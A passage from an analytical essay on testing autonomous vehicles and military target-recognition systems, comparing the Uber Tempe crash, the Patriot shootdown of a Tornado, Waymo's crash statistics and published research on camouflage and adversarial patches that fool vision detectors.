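| Triggering condition | Person crossing with a bicycle, at night and away from a crossing | Friendly aircraft descending towards the battery with a dead transponder |
| Reason to expect the condition | Operators had met jaywalkers on test drives | IFF had performed poorly in many exercises |
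| Time for a person to respond | 2 to 4 seconds | About 1 minute |

The dead transponder is harder to classify than the pedestrian. ISO 21448 leaves faults to other standards, but this fault was in the aircraft, not the Patriot system. For the battery, it was an outside circumstance that exposed the weakness of its criteria. If the "system" is the whole network of aircraft, batteries and headquarters, the same event is a component failure. Engineers who each looked at only the aircraft or only the battery might have assumed, respectively, that the battery would tolerate a failed transponder or that friendly aircraft would reply.

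Both triggering conditions could have been foreseen. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers "routinely", according to one passage of its report, or "occasionally", according to another. Although its software could not handle jaywalkers, the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for them. In the case of Patriot, the Defense Science Board had seen so many reports of poor IFF performance that it was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

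The two systems were designed to avoid opposite errors. Uber's delay was meant to prevent phantom braking, but it made the car slower to react to a real person. Patriot's broad criteria made it less likely to miss an anti-radiation missile, but more likely to label a friendly aircraft as one. In both cases, a person was supposed to correct the error that the design had made more likely.

### Would more miles or firings have helped?

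Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route of the crash about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. The company's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode across all its test sites, none of which involved hitting a pedestrian. By RAND's formula, even if the software had never changed, 50,000 runs without hitting a pedestrian would be compatible with a rate as high as one such accident in every 16,700 runs.

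More miles would probably have led to the same kind of crash eventually, but the miles already driven may have contained evidence of the problem. If the software also changed its labels for other jaywalkers, the recordings would have shown it, even when the car passed safely or the operator took over. The NTSB does not report whether this happened. To find it, testers would have had to look for unstable labels and wrong predictions instead of counting crashes.

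More Patriot firings would have helped even less, because shots at real targets give no information about false ones. Patriot did well against real targets. The Defense Science Board counts nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the war. Eight succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the two losses amount to one in 20,500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 61,400 sorties without a loss, 50% more than in the whole war. Even that figure counts each sortie as one encounter, while the Defense Science Board estimates that 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

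### Creating the rare condition on purpose

A tester can avoid such numbers by bringing the dangerous conditions together deliberately. Suppose that transponders fail on one flight in 100, that one in 50 of the affected aircraft approaches a battery on a path resembling a missile's, and that crews then fire one time in four. These figures are invented, but they produce a realistic rate of losses:

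0.01 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000 flights. If testers switch off the transponder and have the pilot fly the dangerous approach, only the crew's decision remains uncertain. With a one-in-four chance each time, ten approaches give a 94% chance that a crew will try to fire at least once. The missiles would of course have to be disabled.

Testers could have run the first half of such a test without a crew, by feeding the radar track of a descending Tornado into the software and checking whether it produced the missile symbol. This would probably have revealed that the criteria for a missile were too broad, because the inquiry found that the real descent met them. But it would not have shown what soldiers would do when they had a minute to decide, were missing codes and had a weak link to headquarters.

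The findings therefore suggest that Patriot needed a test with realistic traffic and a real crew, as well as a better list of scenarios. This is an inference, because neither the British inquiry nor the Defense Science Board's public summary describes the tests that Patriot had passed before the war. They do describe training that neglected false alarms, and a way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. A test would also have been useless unless someone acted on the result. IFF had already performed poorly in exercises, which exposed part of the problem.

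The Tornado's transponder passed a check by ground staff before the engines started, but that check could not reveal a power failure in the air. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended another check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail.

In Tempe, a better scenario list alone might have exposed the flaw in the software. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged a similar scene on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber already had dummies and a course, so it could have run this test with its own software.

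We can't tell from one crash how many runs the test would have needed. If the software failed in half of such crossings, five runs would have had a 97% chance of showing the problem. If it failed in one out of ten, ten runs would have had a 35% chance of missing it. Testers could have improved their chances by checking how the software labeled the dummy in every run, since the car might stop even if the label was wrong.

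Uber simulated the crash with a later version of its software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of general improvement, because Uber had changed the software after learning exactly what went wrong. A test with a different person and bicycle, or with someone pushing a pram, would have been more informative.

Uber could have identified important test scenarios before the accident by starting with the situations in its own operator training. It could then have checked whether the software could handle each of them, rather than guessing which of thousands of possible dangerous scenes mattered.

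### The person as an untested safeguard

The second weakness in Tempe was the reliance on an operator to notice whatever the software missed, and better software would not have removed it. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. Uber's operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and each uneventful lap may have given her less reason to expect that she would have to intervene on the next one.

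Uber had also made the task harder by having one person both watch the road and record unusual events. Until the autumn of 2017, it had split these jobs between two people in each car. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

Unlike the software's reaction to jaywalkers, the operators' attention could be measured without a new test, because cameras inside the cars recorded where they looked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its rules on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But supervisors usually checked the videos only after someone reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. With a random sample of videos, Uber could have estimated how often its operators, the last safeguard, looked away from the road.

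The Patriot crew were paying attention, but they were not an independent check either. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew trained this way would tend to repeat the software's mistake, particularly when their only other evidence, the missing IFF reply, had already contributed to the software's label.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. The Tempe crash is a reason to be cautious about this remedy, because Uber's operator could take control at any moment but did so only 0.02 seconds before impact. An army that claims its crews will catch false targets should have to test that claim too.

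Suppose the claim is that crews stop at least 90% of attacks on false targets. By RAND's formula, they would have to stop 29 false alarms in a row to support it at 95% confidence. An exercise could present all 29 in an afternoon, but the crews would soon expect them and be more suspicious than in war. One false alarm per eight-hour shift would be more realistic, but would take 232 hours. The exercise should use more than one crew, because one crew's 29 decisions would reveal little about how others behave. It should also include real missile attacks, because a crew could stop every false alarm by never firing.

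Such exercises remain relevant. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F. Officials called the incident preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the investigation found, among other things, that the cruiser and its carrier group lacked opportunities to train together. The missile was not a Patriot, but here too, testing the missile alone could not have revealed that the ship would misidentify a friendly aircraft.

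### Programmed rules and learned labels

The comparison is limited because Patriot applied programmed rules to radar tracks, whereas a newer weapon may use a neural network to classify images. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its return to base, so an engineer could have compared those procedures with Patriot's missile criteria and might have found the overlap without a test flight. A neural network has no written criteria for "tank" that an engineer could compare with the shape of a tractor, so tests with real objects are more important.

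The Uber car was more like Patriot than this suggests. Several of the weaknesses the NTSB identified were in design choices around the classifier. The software discarded an object's earlier positions, treated unknown objects as stationary, and suppressed braking for a second. Engineers could have questioned these choices on paper too.

A weapon with a learned classifier needs similar rules. If its label for an approaching vehicle alternates between "ambulance" and "rocket launcher", the rules must specify whether the software keeps the earlier labels, waits for a stable one or breaks off the attack. Testers can examine this behaviour by feeding the software an artificial sequence of labels before they stage any encounters on a range.

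## Waymo's public crash record and the secrecy of weapons data

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project, whose 1.3 million miles had proved little in 2015. On its safety website, Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would probably have had over the same distance.

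| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the percentages and differences on the website.) The previous release covered 220.6 million miles through March 2026, and Waymo reported 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.23. That rate also works out to three serious crashes, so the count did not change over the next 50.7 million miles. The count may still rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

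No armed force is known to publish anything comparable about target recognition.

### The human benchmark

Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 1 in the suburbs (these numbers are invented). If they drive a fifth of their miles in the centre, their average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. If Waymo drives three-fifths of its miles there, it should be compared with a human average of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8. A weapon tester would need the same correction to compare soldiers who operate mainly in open country with a weapon used mainly in villages.

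Police records also omit unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injuries of any kind. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not correct the other two benchmarks, so if some serious crashes also go unreported, those comparisons understate its advantage.

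Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. A Waymo car that hits a human driver after 100 miles has done no worse, but it would look twice as dangerous if its one crash in 100 miles were compared with the human drivers' one crash in 200. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. An army could make a similar mistake by comparing a weapon's false targets per encounter with soldiers' mistaken attacks per patrol.

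Waymo chose these methods itself, but outsiders reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes of automated cars from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that they judged reportable in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

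### Three serious crashes and too few deaths

A confidence interval gives the range of long-run averages compatible with an observed count. For three serious crashes over this distance, Waymo's method gives an interval of 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 is far below the 58 expected of human drivers, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark or for differences that Waymo lacks the data to adjust for, such as the time of day when people drive.

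Deaths alone are still too rare to show much about how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would result in about 2.4 deaths over the distance Waymo's cars had covered by March 2026 and 3.0 over the distance by June. The June distance is close to the 275 million miles that RAND's formula requires, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

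The Dallas crash happened in August, outside the five areas. If the other two deaths belong in the count, the fleet's true rate could be from a twelfth of RAND's figure to nearly two and a half times that figure. RAND's figure is also a national average that includes freeways. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison.

### Evidence that came only with use

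Waymo could not have had this record before it began to carry passengers. In 2020 its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix, according to figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. Human drivers would have had about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, so even if Waymo's cars had no injury crashes, that would have shown almost nothing about their safety. In 2024 they covered 20.9 million miles in Phoenix.

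Results came first for the more common outcomes. At the current benchmarks, a fleet needs about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it injures people less often than human drivers do. To show the same for serious injuries, it needs 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

In a company blog post, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. But Waymo had about five crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had about 35, and that difference is much too large to be due to chance.

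Using injury data to draw conclusions about deaths assumes that the cars do not prevent many minor crashes while causing a few terrible ones. The record so far supports this assumption, since serious crashes fell by 95% and injury crashes by 82%.

Waymo also combines many versions of its software in the record, because the miles driven by any single version would be too few for a reliable comparison. It therefore cannot use the record to approve a new version, and it assesses each version separately before release.

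### What the critics say

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars without automatic brakes. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mainly shows the benefits of modern braking technology. Waymo points to a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent-model cars driven by humans. This is a good reply to the objection about old cars, but it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober and attentive driver.

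Many of Waymo's cars are also empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 48% of the Waymo cars in their crash sample. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint on all US operators, Jang (2026) attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in crash severity between driverless and human-driven cars to occupancy. But Waymo notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes.

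Waymo's cars used no freeways in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, and nearly half of their crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. The benchmark corrects for much of this by using the same districts and leaving out freeways. The result is sound for those conditions, but it is no evidence about driving in snow, because none of these cities gets much. A car company can postpone its launch in a snowy city until it has tested there, but an army may have to fight in conditions where its weapons have not been tested.

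Cummings makes a more fundamental objection. She argues that claims that AI drives better than people are false because every company relies on remote staff to interpret difficult scenes or control the car. Waymo says its staff provide information when the car sends a request, and that an outside audit found the arrangement in line with industry practice. Either way, the crash record reflects the performance of the car and remote staff together, so it would not predict how the car performs without them. Similarly, a weapon's record with a working radio link would not predict its performance under jamming.

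### Half the crashes, but at what rate?

Half of the 2023 crashes that Cummings sorted by cause were possible false detections, which she inferred from the large share of cars struck from behind. (Mistakes after unexpected actions by others made up 33%, and planning errors 7%.)

Waymo's later record suggests another reason for this large share, which is that other types of crash fell even more than rear-end collisions did. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, or 48%, compared with about 17% for human drivers. Human drivers would have had 169 such collisions over the same distance, about twice as many as Waymo. Injury crashes at intersections fell much further, by 96%.

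If Waymo's cars often braked for nothing, other drivers should hit them from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles struck Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they struck human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Phantom braking is therefore unlikely to be a major cause of Waymo's more serious crashes. This finding does not refute Cummings's classification, which covers an earlier period and also includes other companies and minor bumps.

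A weapon tester who sees that half of all false targets are tractors should be similarly careful. The tractor problem may be getting worse, or the developer may have solved most of the other problems. The tester can't tell which without knowing how many tractors the system encountered.

### The school buses of Austin

Software can also keep making a specific error even when the cars' crash rate is low. In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing and stop signs extended, which is illegal because children may be crossing. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update the software, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The school district had already reported five incidents in November 2025 that followed earlier updates meant to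 solve the problem. In November 2026, Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reported a new federal inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

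Waymo told reporters that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, who it said had once illegally passed stopped buses in Austin more than 10,000 times a year. The school district says it has since reduced that number. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* puts Waymo's total there at two dozen or more. These numbers cannot support a comparison, because they do not include how many stopped buses each group met. A useful rate for this error would count violations per stopped bus met, not per mile, even for a car.

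None of these incidents caused a collision, so they do not appear in the crash rates. According to Infobae, Koopman argues that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such cases. An excellent average could mislead an army in the same way. If ambulances are rare, a weapon could err in 20% of its encounters with them but in only 0.1% of its encounters with protected objects overall.

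### Simulation, test ranges and real streets

Cummings wants physical tests for weapons because the two most common types of failure in automated cars appeared only on real streets. She argues that armies may never discover the equivalent failures in weapons if they test only in simulation.

Her argument has a gap because she does not say which simulations the companies had run or what those simulations had included. The crash data therefore cannot show that better simulations would have missed these failures. Her evidence also comes from traffic, where nobody chose what the cars would meet, rather than from test ranges, where somebody has to choose the scenes, as in a simulator. Testers on a closed course could have discovered the dragging in the Cruise collision only if one of them had thought of putting a dummy under the car.

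One clear advantage of a test range over a simulator is that the sensor and the light are real. Cummings mentions evidence that shadows cause some false detections, and she suspects that low sun causes others. A simulator reproduces such effects only as well as its makers understand them. But testers also need encounters they did not select, such as those on the seeker's flights over working farms, to find objects that nobody thought of. Cummings's evidence supports these flights at least as strongly as it supports the test ranges she recommends.

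### What the companies have to report

Outsiders can examine automated cars largely because NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021. Its Standing General Order applies when the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. At first, companies had to report any physical contact. Since June 2025, the threshold for reporting minor damage has been closer to the one at which human drivers must call the police.

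Raw counts from these reports can make a company look safer or more dangerous than it is. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but its fleet and mileage also grew. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its own, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate, but they cannot do this for most of its competitors.

The companies also write the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues found blacked-out passages in nearly all of the descriptions. They also had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents because companies often reported the same crash several times. Jang had a language model classify the crashes from the companies' descriptions and compared the results with the data fields on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified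 only seven of them that way.

The Cruise collision showed how much can depend on a company's account of a crash. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks after the collision, partly because officials believed Cruise had misrepresented its cars' safety. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The omission came to light because the car had recorded video, the pedestrian was in hospital, and a regulator had the power to demand evidence.

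A military unit that reports on its own strike has similar reasons to leave things out, and fewer people can contradict it. A useful reporting rule for weapons would therefore require the sensor recordings as well as the unit's description of the strike.

### What an army doesn't know

A car records its mileage automatically, but someone has to arrange to count a weapon's encounters, including those in which it correctly ignored what it saw. Five known false targets would mean a false-target rate of 1% if the weapon had encountered 500 protected objects, but 0.01% if it had encountered 50,000.

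The army may also not know what it hit. Police and ambulance crews reach a car crash within minutes, but the site of a strike may lie behind enemy lines or under rubble, and it may be unclear whether a dead man in civilian clothes was a fighter. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes, establishes what it hit in 40 of them, and finds that two of those 40 hit civilian vehicles. The total number of wrong strikes could be anywhere between 2 and 62. The 40 sites may not be representative of the other 60, because investigators can most easily reach places that their own side controls, where the fighting may have been different.

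Missed targets leave even less evidence. An army that never learns of a hidden tank cannot count the weapon's failure to find it.

Weapons testers also lack a human benchmark. Police forces across the United States record the crashes of millions of drivers, but nobody publishes how often soldiers mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one per encounter. An army could estimate this by showing soldiers the recordings from a weapon's test flights and asking them to label the vehicles. The soldiers and the weapon would then see the same vehicles in identical conditions, a closer match than Waymo's reweighting can achieve. But soldiers at a screen are not tired or under fire, so they would probably make fewer errors than in combat. The army would have to decide, as Waymo did, whether to compare the machine with people as they actually perform or with people at their best.

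Even an army that had all these numbers would lack outsiders to check them. IIHS could check Waymo's claims against public data, and a school district exposed an error that the crash rates did not reveal. Outsiders can also report civilian deaths in war, but they rarely know which weapon caused them and almost never know how its software labelled the victims.

### Secrecy and partial remedies

Some of this secrecy is justified. If an army published that its weapon misses 60% of tanks under a certain type of net, the enemy would cover its tanks with that net. Publishing good results can also be dangerous. If the enemy learned that a weapon almost never attacks ambulances, it might move ammunition in them, which would break the law of armed conflict and endanger ambulances carrying the wounded. Sensor recordings can also reveal where an army operates and how well it can see.

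The same secrecy can hide a failed programme from the parliament that pays for it, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose it serves in a given case. But there are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

An independent body could employ testers with security clearance. They would need the raw recordings and the right to run their own trials, because a developer's summary could leave out results from winter or from encounters with ambulances. The NTSB is a partial model, since it is independent of both the car makers and their regulator. The public would see only the testers' verdict, so some people would remain unconvinced, but the testers could block a weapon if the evidence for it was poor.

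Allies could share results. If each of four armies has 750 encounters with protected objects without an error, each alone can support an upper bound of about 0.4% on the false-target rate. Their combined 3,000 encounters support a bound of 0.1%. This works only if all four tested the same version of the software, and the bound holds for their combined mix of conditions. Allies also have a direct interest in sharing, since an American battery shot down the British Tornado. Cummings proposes that the United Nations, NATO and interested countries develop common testing protocols with access to real test sites. She notes that airlines solved many of the problems of early cockpit automation in the 1990s by sharing accident reports.

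An army could also publish its methods and keep the results classified. It could disclose how it defines a false target, how many encounters it requires, which civilian objects it includes and how it treats doubtful cases. A farmer or an aid worker could then point out that the list of objects omits grain augers or ambulances with roof racks. Outsiders could judge how much a pass would mean, though they could not check whether the weapon had passed. The list might help an enemy disguise targets, so the army would have to weigh the risk of publishing each detail, but a sample size or a confidence level reveals very little about how to hide a tank.

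### Learning from use when use kills

Car companies also learned by putting people at risk who had not agreed to take part. The usual defence is that automated cars replace more dangerous drivers, so delay also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

This defence is weaker for weapons, because a new weapon may not replace an existing risk. If a weapon mislabels civilian vehicles half as often as soldiers do, but the army uses it in three times as many encounters, the number of false targets rises by half. A pedestrian put at risk by automated cars in Phoenix may also benefit from safer traffic, but a farmer near the front whose tractor is mistaken for a gun may gain nothing from the weapon.

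Learning from error counts can also be slow. Suppose an army accepts a false-target rate of 0.05%, or an average of one error in 2,000 encounters. A weapon that exactly met this limit would still make three or more errors in its first 2,000 encounters 8% of the time, so the army could not conclude with 95% confidence that a weapon was over the limit until it made a fourth error in those encounters. If the weapon attacks whatever it labels as a target, it would have attacked protected people or objects four times before the statistics justified stopping it.

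An army should therefore not wait for statistical proof before it suspends a weapon. A single unexplained false target can be reason enough to stop and find the cause. NHTSA investigated the school-bus incidents without waiting for a Waymo car to hit a child.

The army can also gather much of the evidence before the weapon attacks anything, starting with flights without a warhead. Operators can then confirm every target while the army counts how often they reject one. They will miss some errors, as the Patriot crew did, so this stage can still cause harm, but it should produce evidence with fewer deaths than letting the weapon attack on its own.

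Some weaknesses will still appear only in combat, when civilians flee along unexpected roads or the enemy changes its methods. The systems therefore have to be monitored in use, and Pentagon plans to judge them by their combat performance rely on this monitoring. But if an army skips the harmless flights because combat will provide the data anyway, it exposes civilians to errors that those flights could have revealed.

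## A DARPA detector against Marines: testing when the other side adapts

In *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book on military AI, the Army veteran and former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial in which US Marines tried to sneak up on a machine built to detect people. The machine was part of Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The programme aimed to let infantry squads work with AI and autonomous systems in fast-moving combat, according to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019).

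For six days, Marines walked around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game against it. Phil Root, the programme's manager (DARPA, 2018), told Scharre that any Marine who touched the robot before it detected him would win. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, all eight Marines won. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree he had stripped.

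If the eight attempts were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that such a Marine had at least a 69% chance of escaping detection. But the Marines in each of the two pairs used the same trick. Counting each pair as one attempt leaves six attempts and lowers the figure to 61%.

The story is also one official's anecdote. It does not include how often the machine detected Marines who walked upright that day, so nobody can calculate how much the tricks helped. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since.

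Even so, the trial illustrates a problem that better software does not remove. The Marines on the seventh day differed from those in the training data mainly in that they had a reason to avoid detection. Recordings set aside from the first six days to check the software would have shown only people walking. The Marines also needed no knowledge of the software to evade it with a box and a tree.

### Stickers on a stop sign

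Researchers had already shown that small alterations to objects could cause errors in the software of automated cars. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier misclassified it as a sign the researchers had chosen beforehand in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The stickers resembled graffiti, so a human driver would probably have ignored them.

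The researchers had two advantages over an ordinary vandal. They had built the classifier and knew its internal numbers, and the classifier received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that software that both finds and classifies signs was not misled.

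The question stayed open after that reply. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently deceived the perception system of a commercial car in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested known alterations on a range of commercial systems. The alterations worked every time against certain functions, but overall they worked much less often than earlier research had suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so a few wrong frames may not change what the car does.

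A rate per frame can therefore overstate the danger per encounter. It could also understate the danger if the software assigns the wrong label first and then keeps it.

### Nets, decals and patterned clothing

Ordinary camouflage is enough to cause problems for detectors of military vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types and tested it on 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles. They also trained a second version, for which they used image-editing software to add camouflage to a quarter of the training pictures.

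Each score below runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both whether the detector identifies the right type of vehicle and how accurately it marks the vehicle's position.

| Test pictures | Trained without camouflage | Trained with added camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Branches and other foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4 | 70.9 |

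Camouflage lowered the first version's score by about 30 points, and the added pictures recovered 13 of them. These scores are not missed-target rates. The pictures came from the web and mostly show vehicles close up, at ground level, where they remain visible under camouflage nets. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types of military vehicle apart.

Printed patterns have had less effect on detectors that work from aerial images. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested decals designed to fool detectors, placing them on the roofs of vehicles in simulated aerial images. The decals hid 3% to 7% of the vehicles from four detectors, but ordinary objects of the same size hid 1% to 5%. The decals' design added at most 2.6 percentage points.

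Software that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle was more vulnerable, and the design added as many as 60 points against one such model. Distance also mattered. Against another model, the decal worked in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up but in under 4% from 50 to 63 metres.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. The decal failed in all 21 usable trials. By RAND's formula, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so 21 trials were too few to show whether it was wrong.

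Many tests in this field use scale models instead of real vehicles. The "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars.

The results for clothing are more striking. In *AdvTiles* (2026), people wearing patterned clothes indoors and outdoors escaped person detectors more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. These results are compatible with those for vehicles, because detecting a person is a different task from telling a Leopard tank from an M1. A tester cannot apply a figure from one of these studies to another sensor, distance or task.

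### From an average to a worst case

Car testers can usually rely on a car's average performance across conditions, because few people gain anything by deceiving a car. If one in every million stop signs a car passed were altered, and the car misread every altered one, its error rate for stop signs would rise by only 0.0001 percentage points.

Suppose a weapon misses 1% of ordinary targets and 30% of those that the enemy has disguised. If d is the share of targets in disguise, the missed-target rate is

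(1 − d) × 0.01 + d × 0.30

When the enemy disguises a fifth of his vehicles, this gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068, or 6.8%. When he disguises four-fifths, it gives 24.2%. Scenario weights would give the right result if the tester knew d, but the enemy chooses d and has good reason to raise it if the disguise works.

He also decides which disguise to use. Suppose testers try ten, and the weapon misses 1% of the targets under nine of them but 30% under the tenth. The average over all ten is 3.9%. That figure is useful only against an enemy who picks disguises at random and never learns. One who discovers the tenth will use it everywhere, and the weapon will miss 30%. If e(a) is the error rate under deception a, the tester therefore needs

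worst case = the highest e(a) among the deceptions a that the enemy can afford

Limiting the enemy to attacks he could carry out in practice makes a large difference. Shrestha and colleagues designed decals for 24 individual images, each for one vehicle seen from one exact position, and every decal worked. A single printable decal meant for any vehicle and any view worked in 42% of the same images. An enemy cannot know the exact image a sensor will record, so the 100% success rate overstates what he could achieve.

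The labour a deception requires can also change which one testers should focus on. In an invented example, an enemy has 100 tanks and 200 hours of labour. A net takes two hours to fit and raises the chance that the weapon misses the tank from 1% to 15%. A false truck body takes 20 hours and raises it to 60%. With nets on all 100 tanks, the weapon misses 15 on average. With truck bodies on ten tanks, it misses six of those and about one of the other 90, or seven in all. The net is therefore the greater problem, although a truck body hides a single tank better.

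The enemy's best camouflage may change whenever the developer improves the software. Against the first version of Stein and colleagues' detector, an enemy would have chosen branches. Against the retrained version, he might switch to multi-spectral covers, for which the score had fallen slightly. This ranking is uncertain, because the scores varied between training runs and the pictures of these covers included fewer types of vehicle. The lowest score still rose from 54.1 to 70.9, so the retraining helped even against an enemy who always chose the best camouflage.

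### Which deceptions endanger civilians

Most of these experiments are about hiding, which leads to missed targets. The risk to civilians comes mainly from how the army responds. If nets lower tanks' scores, the army may lower its threshold to find them again, and the weapon will then also attack more buses.

The same thing can happen when an enemy makes a target look civilian. Houthi forces have attacked ships in the Red Sea with fishing boats, and some attack boats carried dummies as crew. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) examines how a port could recognise such craft. In digital tests, specially designed patches on the hull hid attack boats from camera software in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 attempts made an attack boat look like a fishing or pleasure boat.

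That zero is less reassuring than it looks. The attempts reused a few dozen images, so they count for far fewer than 420 independent trials. Reifschneider also notes that patches often did change the labels of cars in an earlier study. An attacker could instead use a real fishing boat, which would need no patch.

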